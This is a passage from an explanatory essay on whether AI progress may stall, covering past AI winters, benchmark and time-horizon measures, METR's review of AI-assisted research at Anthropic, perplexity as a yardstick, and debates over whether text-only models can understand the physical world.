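Expert systems revived funding for AI around 1980. Their programmers gave up on general reasoning and wrote what a specialist knew about one narrow job as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. One such system, XCON, checked customers' orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. But programmers had to interview experts to get every rule, the rules interfered with each other as their number grew, and the systems could not learn. They also gave absurd answers to questions just outside their field. The market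 for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, and Japan closed its Fifth Generation project in 1992 without reaching its main goals.

AI recovered from the second winter through programs that learn from data. These used statistical methods for speech and translation in the 1990s, then deep neural networks after AlexNet in 2012. Backpropagation, the technique for training networks with many layers, dated from the 1970s and became widely known in 1986, but it needed far more data and computing power than anyone had at the time.

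The AI winters are a fair precedent for people who expect a stall of five or ten years that ends with a different method. They are a weaker guide to how a stall would look in measurements, because "winter" describes funding and mood, and nobody had an index of general ability in 1975. Funders left because very little worked outside the laboratory, which is hard to say of today's AI products, with their tens of billions of dollars in sales.

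### Three recent claims of a stall

In March 2022, Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus, that the scores that rose with scale did not measure real comprehension and that deep learning might already be close to diminishing returns. He proposed combining neural networks with explicit symbols as the way forward. Later that month, DeepMind reported that its Chinchilla model scored 67.5% on the MMLU exam. A year later, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, slightly below the estimated level of human specialists.

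The article was badly timed as a forecast about scaling. Marcus was right that models would remain unreliable, because they still state falsehoods with confidence. He can also point out that current systems make heavy use of symbolic tools such as calculators, program code and proof checkers, but the models learned to use those tools mostly through more deep learning.

The next predictions of a stall had better sources. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. A few weeks later OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model. Obsolete's *We are in a New Paradigm of AI Progress*, written the same day, lists the results. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished research-level problems, rose from about 2% to 25%, and the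 best score on SWE-bench rose from 4.4% a year earlier to 72%. These were OpenAI's own figures. When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 on FrontierMath in April 2025, it scored only about 10%, which was still a large jump from 2%. Obsolete argued that progress had become hard to see for anyone outside mathematics, science and programming, where the biggest gains were.

The reports about Orion may still have been right about pre-training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released previously private figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for the prediction error of the company's models on text kept out of the training data. The errors were measured after pre-training and before any reinforcement learning. GPT-3.5 had an error of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out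 that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. The exception is Orion, a larger model released as GPT-4.5.

If that reading is correct, pre-training at OpenAI nearly plateaued from 2023 to late 2025, and users hardly noticed because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning still improved the product. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. One possible cause is that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. If the newer tokens contain more text on average, each one is harder to predict, so later models look worse than they are.

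After GPT-5 disappointed users in August 2025, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker, "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" METR's January 2026 table gives GPT-5 a time horizon of 214 minutes, compared with 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released less than six months earlier. That is a doubling about every three months, which supports Wiblin's view that GPT-5 was on trend. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Many of the disappointed users saw little improvement because they had tried GPT-5 on everyday questions that GPT-4 already answered well.

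Three premature predictions in four years do not show that the next prediction of a stall will be wrong, and optimists have been wrong too. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would surpass them within five years. On benchmarks, though, forecasters have mostly underestimated progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The institute found in 2026 that its median expert still underestimates progress.

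### What the current measures can detect

Epoch AI's index gets round the problem of short-lived benchmarks by linking old ones to new ones. It assumes that model $m$ scores on benchmark $b$ as follows:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values that best match all the known scores. GPT-4 and a 2026 model can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as a chain of other models with shared benchmarks connects them.

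GPT-4 scores 125.8 on this index, GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September 2026, scores 167. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. From GPT-5 to Astra, the score rose by about 16 points a year. By this measure, progress has been fast since 2024, with no slowdown and no clear further acceleration.

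METR's time horizon has the advantage of being measured in units people understand, such as minutes and hours. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from one-second steps to problems that take an expert a full day, and measured each task's difficulty by the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR then fits a curve of a model's success rate against task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

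A model's time horizon depends heavily on the choice of a 50% success rate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Ord's simple model, which assumes a constant chance of failure per minute, would put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes. The reported figure is much lower, so length is only part of what makes a task hard for a model, and Opus 4.5 failed some short tasks while finishing some long ones.

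*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that time horizons would go back to growing more slowly in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of computing budgets. The forecast is specific and reasonable, but METR's tasks can no longer test it. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its current tasks give unreliable results above that length, so a slowdown among the best models would now be as hard to detect as a speed-up.

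Single benchmarks saturate even faster, and one that saturates in a year or so cannot reveal a stall of several years. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the problems and reduced their number to 43 in between. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, rose from under 1% to 62.7% in six months.

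### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public indices also miss models that companies do not release publicly. This mattered in spring 2026, when Mythos Preview scored well above the previous trend on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The estimated increase in growth depended on where the trend was assumed to bend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that with the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, while a different bend point gave a factor of 4.28.

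In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered four explanations. The result could be a fluke, or reflect a company catching up after lagging on the index. Anthropic could have used an unusual amount of computation to train Mythos, since the model cost about five times as much to use. The model could have learned general planning and error-correction skills that work on tasks of any length. Or AI could already be speeding up Anthropic's research. Todd found the first two explanations most plausible.

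METR has since examined the question from inside Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff were at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal benchmark scores, training records, headcounts and figures on AI use. METR took no payment and did not try the unreleased models itself.

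Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the several estimates from the benchmark part of the evidence. The table adds the growth of Epoch AI's public index since GPT-5, compared with that index's trend since 2024.

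| Models and method | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Best released model since GPT-5, Epoch AI's index | About 1.1 times |

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. A point on the index has no meaning outside the fitted formula, so an analyst who assumes that the hardest tasks are further apart will find faster recent growth. METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

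METR suggests two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The first explanation would also help explain why the public index looks so steady. But every estimate in the table is above 1, so the evidence that the leading developers are not slowing down on these tasks is much stronger than the evidence that one of them has doubled its speed.

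METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, which counts against one of Todd's two favoured explanations. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. People still direct the work. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though staff described "signs of life".

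In informal polls, staff estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and its research has found that programmers greatly overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Higher productivity also doesn't speed up progress by the same amount, because researchers who write code faster still have to wait for chips. Todd calculates that a 1.6-fold rise in researchers' productivity would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast, and cites Anthropic's estimate that a fourfold rise would less than double the pace of progress.

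METR also looked for the limits described in the previous section and saw no evidence that algorithms, training computation, computation for experiments or data would seriously obstruct progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more details, and it was not confident in its latest view. The finding is useful evidence against a stall in 2027 caused by a shortage of inputs, but not against the slowdown that Benjamin Todd expects around 2030.

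Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during or before the work, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed their contribution.

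Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than its private figures. Brinsa reports that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document put the central estimate just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted many of METR's conclusions. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving other developers a roadmap and promised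 Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

### Could faster research run away?

Five weeks before METR published, the technologist Ramez Naam made the best-known case against expecting an intelligence explosion (Naam, 2026, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*). He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but argues that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, because each further gain takes more resources and better ideas are harder to find. He saw no acceleration in the public data, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

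A very simple model, much cruder than Naam's own, makes the claim easier to follow. Suppose that an outside improvement speeds up research by one unit, that the better models it produces add a further $g$ units, and that those add $g^2$. The total is

$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$$

as long as $g$ is below 1. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit and progress runs away. If the feedback needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger to get there, $g$ is now between 0.1 and 0.2, so it multiplies outside improvements by 1.1 to 1.25. At $g = 0.5$ it would double them and still not run away. METR did not estimate $g$, but a doubling due mainly to AI would suggest a stronger loop than Naam found and a weaker one than an explosion requires.

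Supporters of METR's conclusion reply that Naam had only public models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says the acceleration shows up only when the data include internal models. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate only from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. More importantly, it made a one-off jump with Mythos a less likely explanation. Mowshowitz also takes a naive extrapolation to mean that fully automated self-improvement may be less than a year away, a claim that goes far beyond a study in which AI mainly assisted human researchers.

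The disagreement about diminishing returns is harder to settle. Naam sees returns diminishing sharply in public data, while METR did not see them diminishing strongly in private data, most of which Anthropic has withheld. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Pachocki's essay offers a measure that does not depend on anyone writing harder tests. Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the prediction error, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. GPT-3.5's error of 0.99 gives a perplexity of 2.7, and GPT-4's error of 0.91 gives 2.5. OpenAI measures the error on its internal code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose, so these errors can be well below 1.82, the minimum that the Chinchilla formula gives for Chinchilla's text.

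Pachocki reports that a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at an error of about 0.76, which is a perplexity of 2.1. He expects more new capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on a value that none of them will pass until they can monitor AI behaviour better. He did not name a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

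OpenAI's curve falls steeply in 2026. The company attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models. METR, by contrast, guessed that AI was responsible for most of Anthropic's speed-up. The two companies may have sped up for different reasons, but it is just as possible that neither can separate the causes well.

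Comparing different companies' models is difficult for now. Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the figure for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could make this comparison only because it had OpenAI's test data and used the same tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, suggested measuring the error per byte of text instead, which would remove the effect of different tokens. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate. thezvi notes that mathematical ability and perplexity improved over the same years, which doesn't establish that one caused the other.

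Perplexity is also a weak way to detect a stall for a more basic reason: nobody knows the lowest error possible on OpenAI's code. If it is 0.5, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 eliminated 37% of the avoidable error. If it is 0.6, the same fall eliminated 48%. As models approach the minimum, the curve has to flatten even if their abilities keep rising, and Pachocki expects small gains near the minimum to bring larger leaps in ability. Perplexity also leaves out improvements from longer reasoning. It barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though AI progressed rapidly in those years.

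### Skills outside the measurements

Most of these measures use tasks that a computer can set and grade. METR warned that its result may hold only for such tasks and not for "messy" ones, Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. High scores have misled people before. Second Thoughts notes that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most work.

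METR's time horizons are based largely on programming and related computer work, and Epoch AI's index relies heavily on mathematics, science and code. Neither measures whether a system can carry a tray through a crowded room, remember a client's preferences from last year or notice that a colleague has misunderstood an instruction. A model could gain another 20 points on the index without getting better at any of these tasks.

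## Can a system trained only on text understand the physical world?

A language model can explain how to carry a tray through a crowded room because people have written about trays, crowds and spilled drinks. The dispute over whether such a system understands its own explanation predates chatbots. Some philosophers and computer scientists think people learn what words mean by seeing and handling the things the words stand for. In their view, a system that has only read text lacks something it needs for understanding, and more text cannot supply it.

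### Words that lead only to other words

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every entry defines unfamiliar characters with more unfamiliar characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad thought that a program that manipulates symbols by rules is in the same position. Its symbols mean something to the people who read them, but nothing inside the program connects them to things. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) raises the same problem for current models, asking whether their tokens connect to anything beyond other tokens.

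Harnad also proposed a solution, in which a system would first learn to sort its sensory input into categories, telling horses from other animals and stripes from other patterns, and attach a name to each category. It could then learn many other words from descriptions. For example, a person who can recognise horses and stripes can identify a zebra at first sight after being told that it is a striped horse. So even on Harnad's account, most of a vocabulary can come from language, provided that some of it is directly connected to the world.

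Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the argument to language models in 2020. They imagine two English speakers on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders. The octopus handles small talk well, but when the islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it turned out, it does not know what a coconut is. When she writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with a few sticks, it cannot help. Bender and Koller define meaning as the link between an expression and what the speaker intends to convey. They conclude that the octopus cannot learn this link because it has only ever received expressions.

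Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears and catapults. One reason is that they have read what millions of people wrote about bears, sticks and levers, while the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment overheard only two people. Another is that developers no longer train models only to continue text. Bender and Koller also argued that a system that reads Java programs but never sees one run cannot learn what the programs do. Current models do run programs during reinforcement learning, and their programming has improved very fast. This fits the idea that contact with the things text describes matters, although the companies' heavy investment in coding is another explanation.

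In 2021, William Merrill and colleagues used mathematics to study the limits of learning from text. They imagined a learner that can find out whether two expressions are equivalent in a given context, as someone reading programs could from the checks that programmers write into their code. The learner can work out which expressions are equivalent in general if every expression means the same thing wherever it occurs, but for some languages in which meaning depends on context, no procedure can do this. Meaning in human language depends heavily on context, but the proof concerns the worst case and does not show how much a learner could work out in practice.

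*Experience Grounds Language* (2020), by Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, sorts the possible sources of language learning into five "world scopes", each wider than the one before.

| World scope | What the learner receives | What it could learn there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Corpus | A selected body of text | Which words go together |
| 2. Internet | Text about nearly everything | How people say they cook a mango |
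| 3. Perception | Pictures, sound and video as well | What a ripe mango looks like |
| 4. Embodiment | The chance to act and observe the result | How hard it can squeeze a mango |
| 5. Social | Other people to deal with | That "it's cold in here" can be a request |

Bisk and colleagues placed most language research of the time in the internet scope. The leading models of 2026 also learn from images, and agents that run programs can act in limited ways. Arguments about text-only systems therefore apply only partly to the newest products.

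In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report from an August 2025 meeting of neuroscientists and engineers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that general intelligence requires embodiment, meaning a real or simulated body whose actions change what the system senses next. Their main reason is that every agent people agree is intelligent has a body. But all of these agents also have a metabolism and parents, so they cannot show which of their shared features intelligence requires. Fellous and colleagues also acknowledge that language models, though trained on text, seem to have an internal model of the world.

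### Meaning, knowledge and efficiency

People who say that text is not enough may mean that a text-only system has no real understanding, whatever it can do. They may instead mean that text leaves out knowledge that some tasks require, or that a system could in principle learn what it needs from text, but only from impractically large amounts of it.

The claim that text-only systems lack understanding does not bear directly on whether AI progress will stall. If a system designs a sound bridge, the bridge will stand even if the word "steel" means nothing to the system. Missing knowledge, however, would limit what a system can do, and inefficient learning would make further progress slow and expensive.

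Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires senses. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), David Chalmers argues that a "pure thinker", a being with no senses at all, is possible. It could do mathematics or reflect on its own existence. If that is right, the lack of senses alone doesn't prove that a language model cannot think. Even so, a being without senses might know very little about physical objects.

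In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue for a more direct connection between language models and the world. A thermometer reading is about temperature because temperature causes it and because people made the instrument to track temperature. They think a model's internal states can be about the world for similar reasons. The world shaped what people wrote, the writing shaped the model, and further training with human feedback can favour internal states that help the model get the facts right. They also argue that a model doesn't need a camera or a body for this kind of connection, and that having one wouldn't guarantee it, since a system could receive camera images without using them to represent anything outside itself.

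The reply is a persuasive argument that the word "coconut" in a model refers to coconuts. It doesn't show how much the model knows about coconuts, which depends on what its training text contains.

### LeCun's comparison

The best-known argument that text contains too little is a piece of arithmetic by Yann LeCun. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his latest version in November 2026. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet, at about three bytes per token:

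$$(20\text{ to }30) \times 10^{12} \times 3 \text{ bytes} = 60\text{ to }90 \text{ terabytes}$$

By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ s} \times 2 \text{ MB/s} \approx 115 \text{ terabytes}$$

Yann LeCun estimates that the text used to train a large language model and the visual data a small child has taken in each amount to about 100 terabytes. A person would need thousands of years to read that much text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

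His figures have changed a lot. In a 2023 post that Business Today's *‘Humans get a lot smarter than that’* reproduces, he estimated that the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second and calculated that a two-year-old had seen 30 times as much data as a language model is trained on. He has since cut his estimate of the rate tenfold and raised his estimate of the amount of text. By the November figures, a four-year-old has seen only 1.3 to 1.9 times as much. His conclusion did not change when the ratio fell from 30 to less than 2, so it must depend on something else.

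Raw bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a predictable token takes few bits to store. The Chinchilla model's error of about 1.97, from the scaling law discussed earlier, corresponds to 2.8 bits per token. At that rate, 20 to 30 trillion tokens compress to between 7 and 11 terabytes. Visual data compresses much further, because a child's view of the kitchen hardly changes from one second to the next.

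Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that human behaviour, from typing to playing video games, expresses only about 10 bits of information a second. Over 16,000 hours that comes to 72 megabytes. This figure measures what people do, not what they store, so it doesn't show how much a child learns. The two ways of counting differ by a factor of more than a million, and neither measures knowledge.

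LeCun argued in the same 2023 post that video has more to teach than text because it is more redundant. He has a point, since a learner can find patterns only in data that repeats itself. But once a child has learned that cups fall when pushed off a table, the thousandth falling cup adds little, so the same redundancy makes most of the 115 terabytes dispensable.

A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein shows another problem with counting bytes. They raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in a striped drum, where one kitten walked and pulled the other round in a small basket, so that both received nearly the same visual input. The kittens that walked learned to put out their paws before touching a surface and to avoid a steep drop. The passengers did neither until they had been free to move around for a while. The experiment supports LeCun's wider view that action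 matters, at least for guiding movement by sight, and means that a camera feed of the right size would not replace moving around.

At a summit in India in February 2026, LeCun said that the public text on the internet amounts to about 30 minutes of uploads to YouTube, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. This may be the most important figure for judging whether AI progress will stall. If models need visual data to progress, developers have an enormous supply of it. LeCun is pessimistic because he thinks the methods behind language models fail on continuous, noisy data such as video, not because of how much text there is.

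LeCun's position is sometimes less absolute. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that he allowed in June that better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way", which is a claim about efficiency. His company, AMI Labs, had raised $1.03 billion in March to build an alternative. In July he made the comparison with a child again while explaining why he left Meta to start the company, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

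### What people born blind know about appearance

Children born blind receive none of LeCun's 115 terabytes of visual data, but they grow up to be intelligent adults. Their knowledge of the visible world shows how much people can learn about it without sight.

Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) compared 20 adults blind from birth with sighted adults. Participants ranked animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups agreed substantially on everything except colour. Colour is the easiest of these features to put into words, so the blind participants should have done best on it if they had learned about appearance by remembering descriptions. Their mistakes suggest that they reasoned from what kind of animal each one was and where it lived. For example, someone who knows that a bat is a mammal can infer that it has fur without being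 told.

In 2021 Kim, Bedny and two colleagues found that blind people had a good understanding of how colour works, despite some gaps in their knowledge of which things have which colour. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. They also made similar predictions about objects the researchers had invented.

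People born blind probably learn much of what they know about color from language. Many of them associate red with heat and blue with cold, as sighted people do. Qiawen Liu, Jeroen van Paridon and Gary Lupyan (2025) found that word patterns in ordinary text predict many such associations, including some that writers rarely state outright.

These studies are strong evidence that general intelligence requires neither sight nor the amount of data sight provides. They are weaker evidence about text-only systems, because a blind child still handles objects, hears where sounds come from, walks into furniture and talks with people who respond. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language through touch. Nobody has grown up with language as their only contact with the world, so only experiments on machines can test that case.

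### What text-only models recover

Language models can learn something about how colours relate to each other from text alone, such as that orange is closer to red than to blue. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared the distances between language models' internal representations of colour terms with distances in a colour space based on human perception. The two arrangements matched significantly better than chance, and the match was closer for warm colours than for cool ones.

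Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024) had GPT models rate the similarity of pairs of colours, musical pitches, tastes, consonants and other sensations from written descriptions, which for colours were computer codes. The ratings correlated with human ones in all six areas and reproduced the colour wheel, in which violet lies next to red although they are at opposite ends of the spectrum. GPT-4, which was also trained on images, was not consistently better at the visual comparisons.

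Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) did something similar for geography. They fed thousands of place names to Llama 2, a text-only model from Meta, and recorded its internal activity. They fitted a linear formula that turned this activity into latitude and longitude for some of the places, then tested it on the rest. For the largest version of the model, the formula accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in location across the world. It did much worse for places within New York City, so the model evidently learned the layout of the world fairly well from text but not the layout of a city. The results also don't prove that the model uses this information to answer questions.

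Text carries practical knowledge as well. In 2019 Bisk and colleagues published PIQA, a test in which a system chooses the better of two ways to achieve an everyday physical goal. People scored 95% and the best models about 77%. A year later GPT-3, which was trained only on text, reached about 83%, although its developers warned that some questions might have appeared in its training data.

Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) published the most direct study of what text leaves out, in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They took two existing collections of human word ratings, from 829 and 3,500 people, and had models rate the same words, about 4,442 in all. Some ratings had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a word is or how early people learn it. Others covered how strongly people experience a thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body, and the rest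 covered action, such as how much people use their hands or feet with that thing.

The models' ratings matched people's most closely where the ratings had little to do with the senses, less closely on sensory ratings, and least on those about action. This order matches the grounding argument's prediction and fits the world scopes well. Models also trained on images came closer to people on ratings related to vision. That comparison is less reliable, because these models differed from the others in several ways, and Marjieh's group found no consistent benefit from training on images. The ratings also measure how people experience things, so a model that misjudges how much a person uses their feet in "dancing" may still give accurate instructions for a waltz.

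### Do models of text and images converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola expect good models of images and good models of text to arrive at the same internal representation of the world, because images and text both come from that world. If they are right, a text-only model would come to represent much of the visible world's structure as it improved.

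They tested this on about a thousand pictures with captions. For each picture $i$, they found the $k$ other pictures that a vision model treated as most similar, and called this set $V_i$. For its caption they found the $k$ captions that a language model treated as most similar, and called it $T_i$. Alignment is the average overlap between the two sets:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|V_i \cap T_i|}{k}$$

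With $k = 10$, two unrelated models would score about 0.01. Alignment rose steadily with the quality of the language model, but the highest score was only about 0.16, which means the two models agreed, on average, on fewer than two of the ten pictures most like a given one. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is a strong result with a lot of noise or a sign of large remaining differences.

Later work weakens the claim. Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić (2026) found that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly for statistical reasons unrelated to what they have learned. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though models still agreed on which items are close neighbours. Sophia Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that alignment fell considerably when they increased the number of items from about a thousand to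 millions. This makes sense because a terrier's nearest neighbour in a small collection may be any dog, while in a huge one it has to be another terrier in a similar pose, and captions rarely mention pose.

These results are consistent with the findings on the New York City map and on blind participants' knowledge of colour. Text conveys the broad structure of the physical world surprisingly well but loses much of the detail that people don't bother to write down.

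It is uncertain whether adding sensory data would produce deeper understanding. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict the next positions well, then tested whether it had learned the law behind them. When they adapted it to predict forces, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravity, because it had found shortcuts that worked for orbits. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* reports that the team tested five categories of predictive models, and that the models matched the true system less well as its complexity increased. Critics of language models often cite this study, but the network learned from positions rather than text, so training only on text cannot explain its failure.

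### Does experience make learning cheaper?

Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on realistic amounts of text, uses 100 million words as a rough upper limit for what a child hears by about age 13. A model trained on twenty trillion tokens gets around 200,000 times as much. If seeing and touching things explains the difference, developers who rely on text are using a very inefficient method.

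Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) showed that a network can learn what some words refer to from a small amount of visual experience. They trained a small network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn on one child's head between the ages of 6 and 25 months, together with what people said at the time. When given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did not, however, learn to use language anything like a toddler does.

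Training language models on images as well as text has done little to help them learn language faster. Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas (2024) found that pictures helped models learn word meanings mainly when there was very little text, and that richer text sometimes cancelled the advantage. In the 2024 BabyLM competition, no entry that combined images and text beat the organisers' baseline models. This may be because the networks were bad at combining the two. Children also choose what to look at, pick things up and get answers from adults, and none of these experiments gave models those opportunities.

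For now, the claim that text is too inefficient to learn from gives little reason to expect a general stall in AI progress. Efficiency matters less when data is plentiful, as text is for most subjects. The argument is stronger for knowledge that people seldom write down, such as how tightly to grip a wet glass.

### Einstein's elevator

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in a position paper, *LLMs can't jump* (2026), that a system trained on text might know a great deal about the world and still be unable to make the discoveries that start new sciences. IT之家 connects the paper with LeCun's views.

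Zahavy follows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in dividing reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction, which Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans. In deduction, a person knows that all the beans in the bag are white and that these beans came from the bag, and concludes that these beans are white. In induction, she repeatedly draws white beans from the bag and concludes that all the beans in it are white. In abduction, she finds white beans on the table, knows that the bag contains only white beans, and guesses that these came from the bag. The guess may be wrong, but it introduces an explanation that neither fact contained.

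Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction. To show that this is not enough, he asks whether a model with the knowledge available to Einstein could have invented general relativity. Induction would have helped little, because a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost none to reduce. Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost every measurement, and the one known exception, a small drift in the orbit of Mercury, seemed to be caused by an undiscovered planet.

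Much of the later work could have been done by deduction. Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations in 1912 and 1913 but rejected them because of a mistaken assumption about weak gravity, which delayed them by two years. Zahavy accepts that a current model, given Einstein's starting assumptions, could plausibly derive the theory and might catch the mistake.

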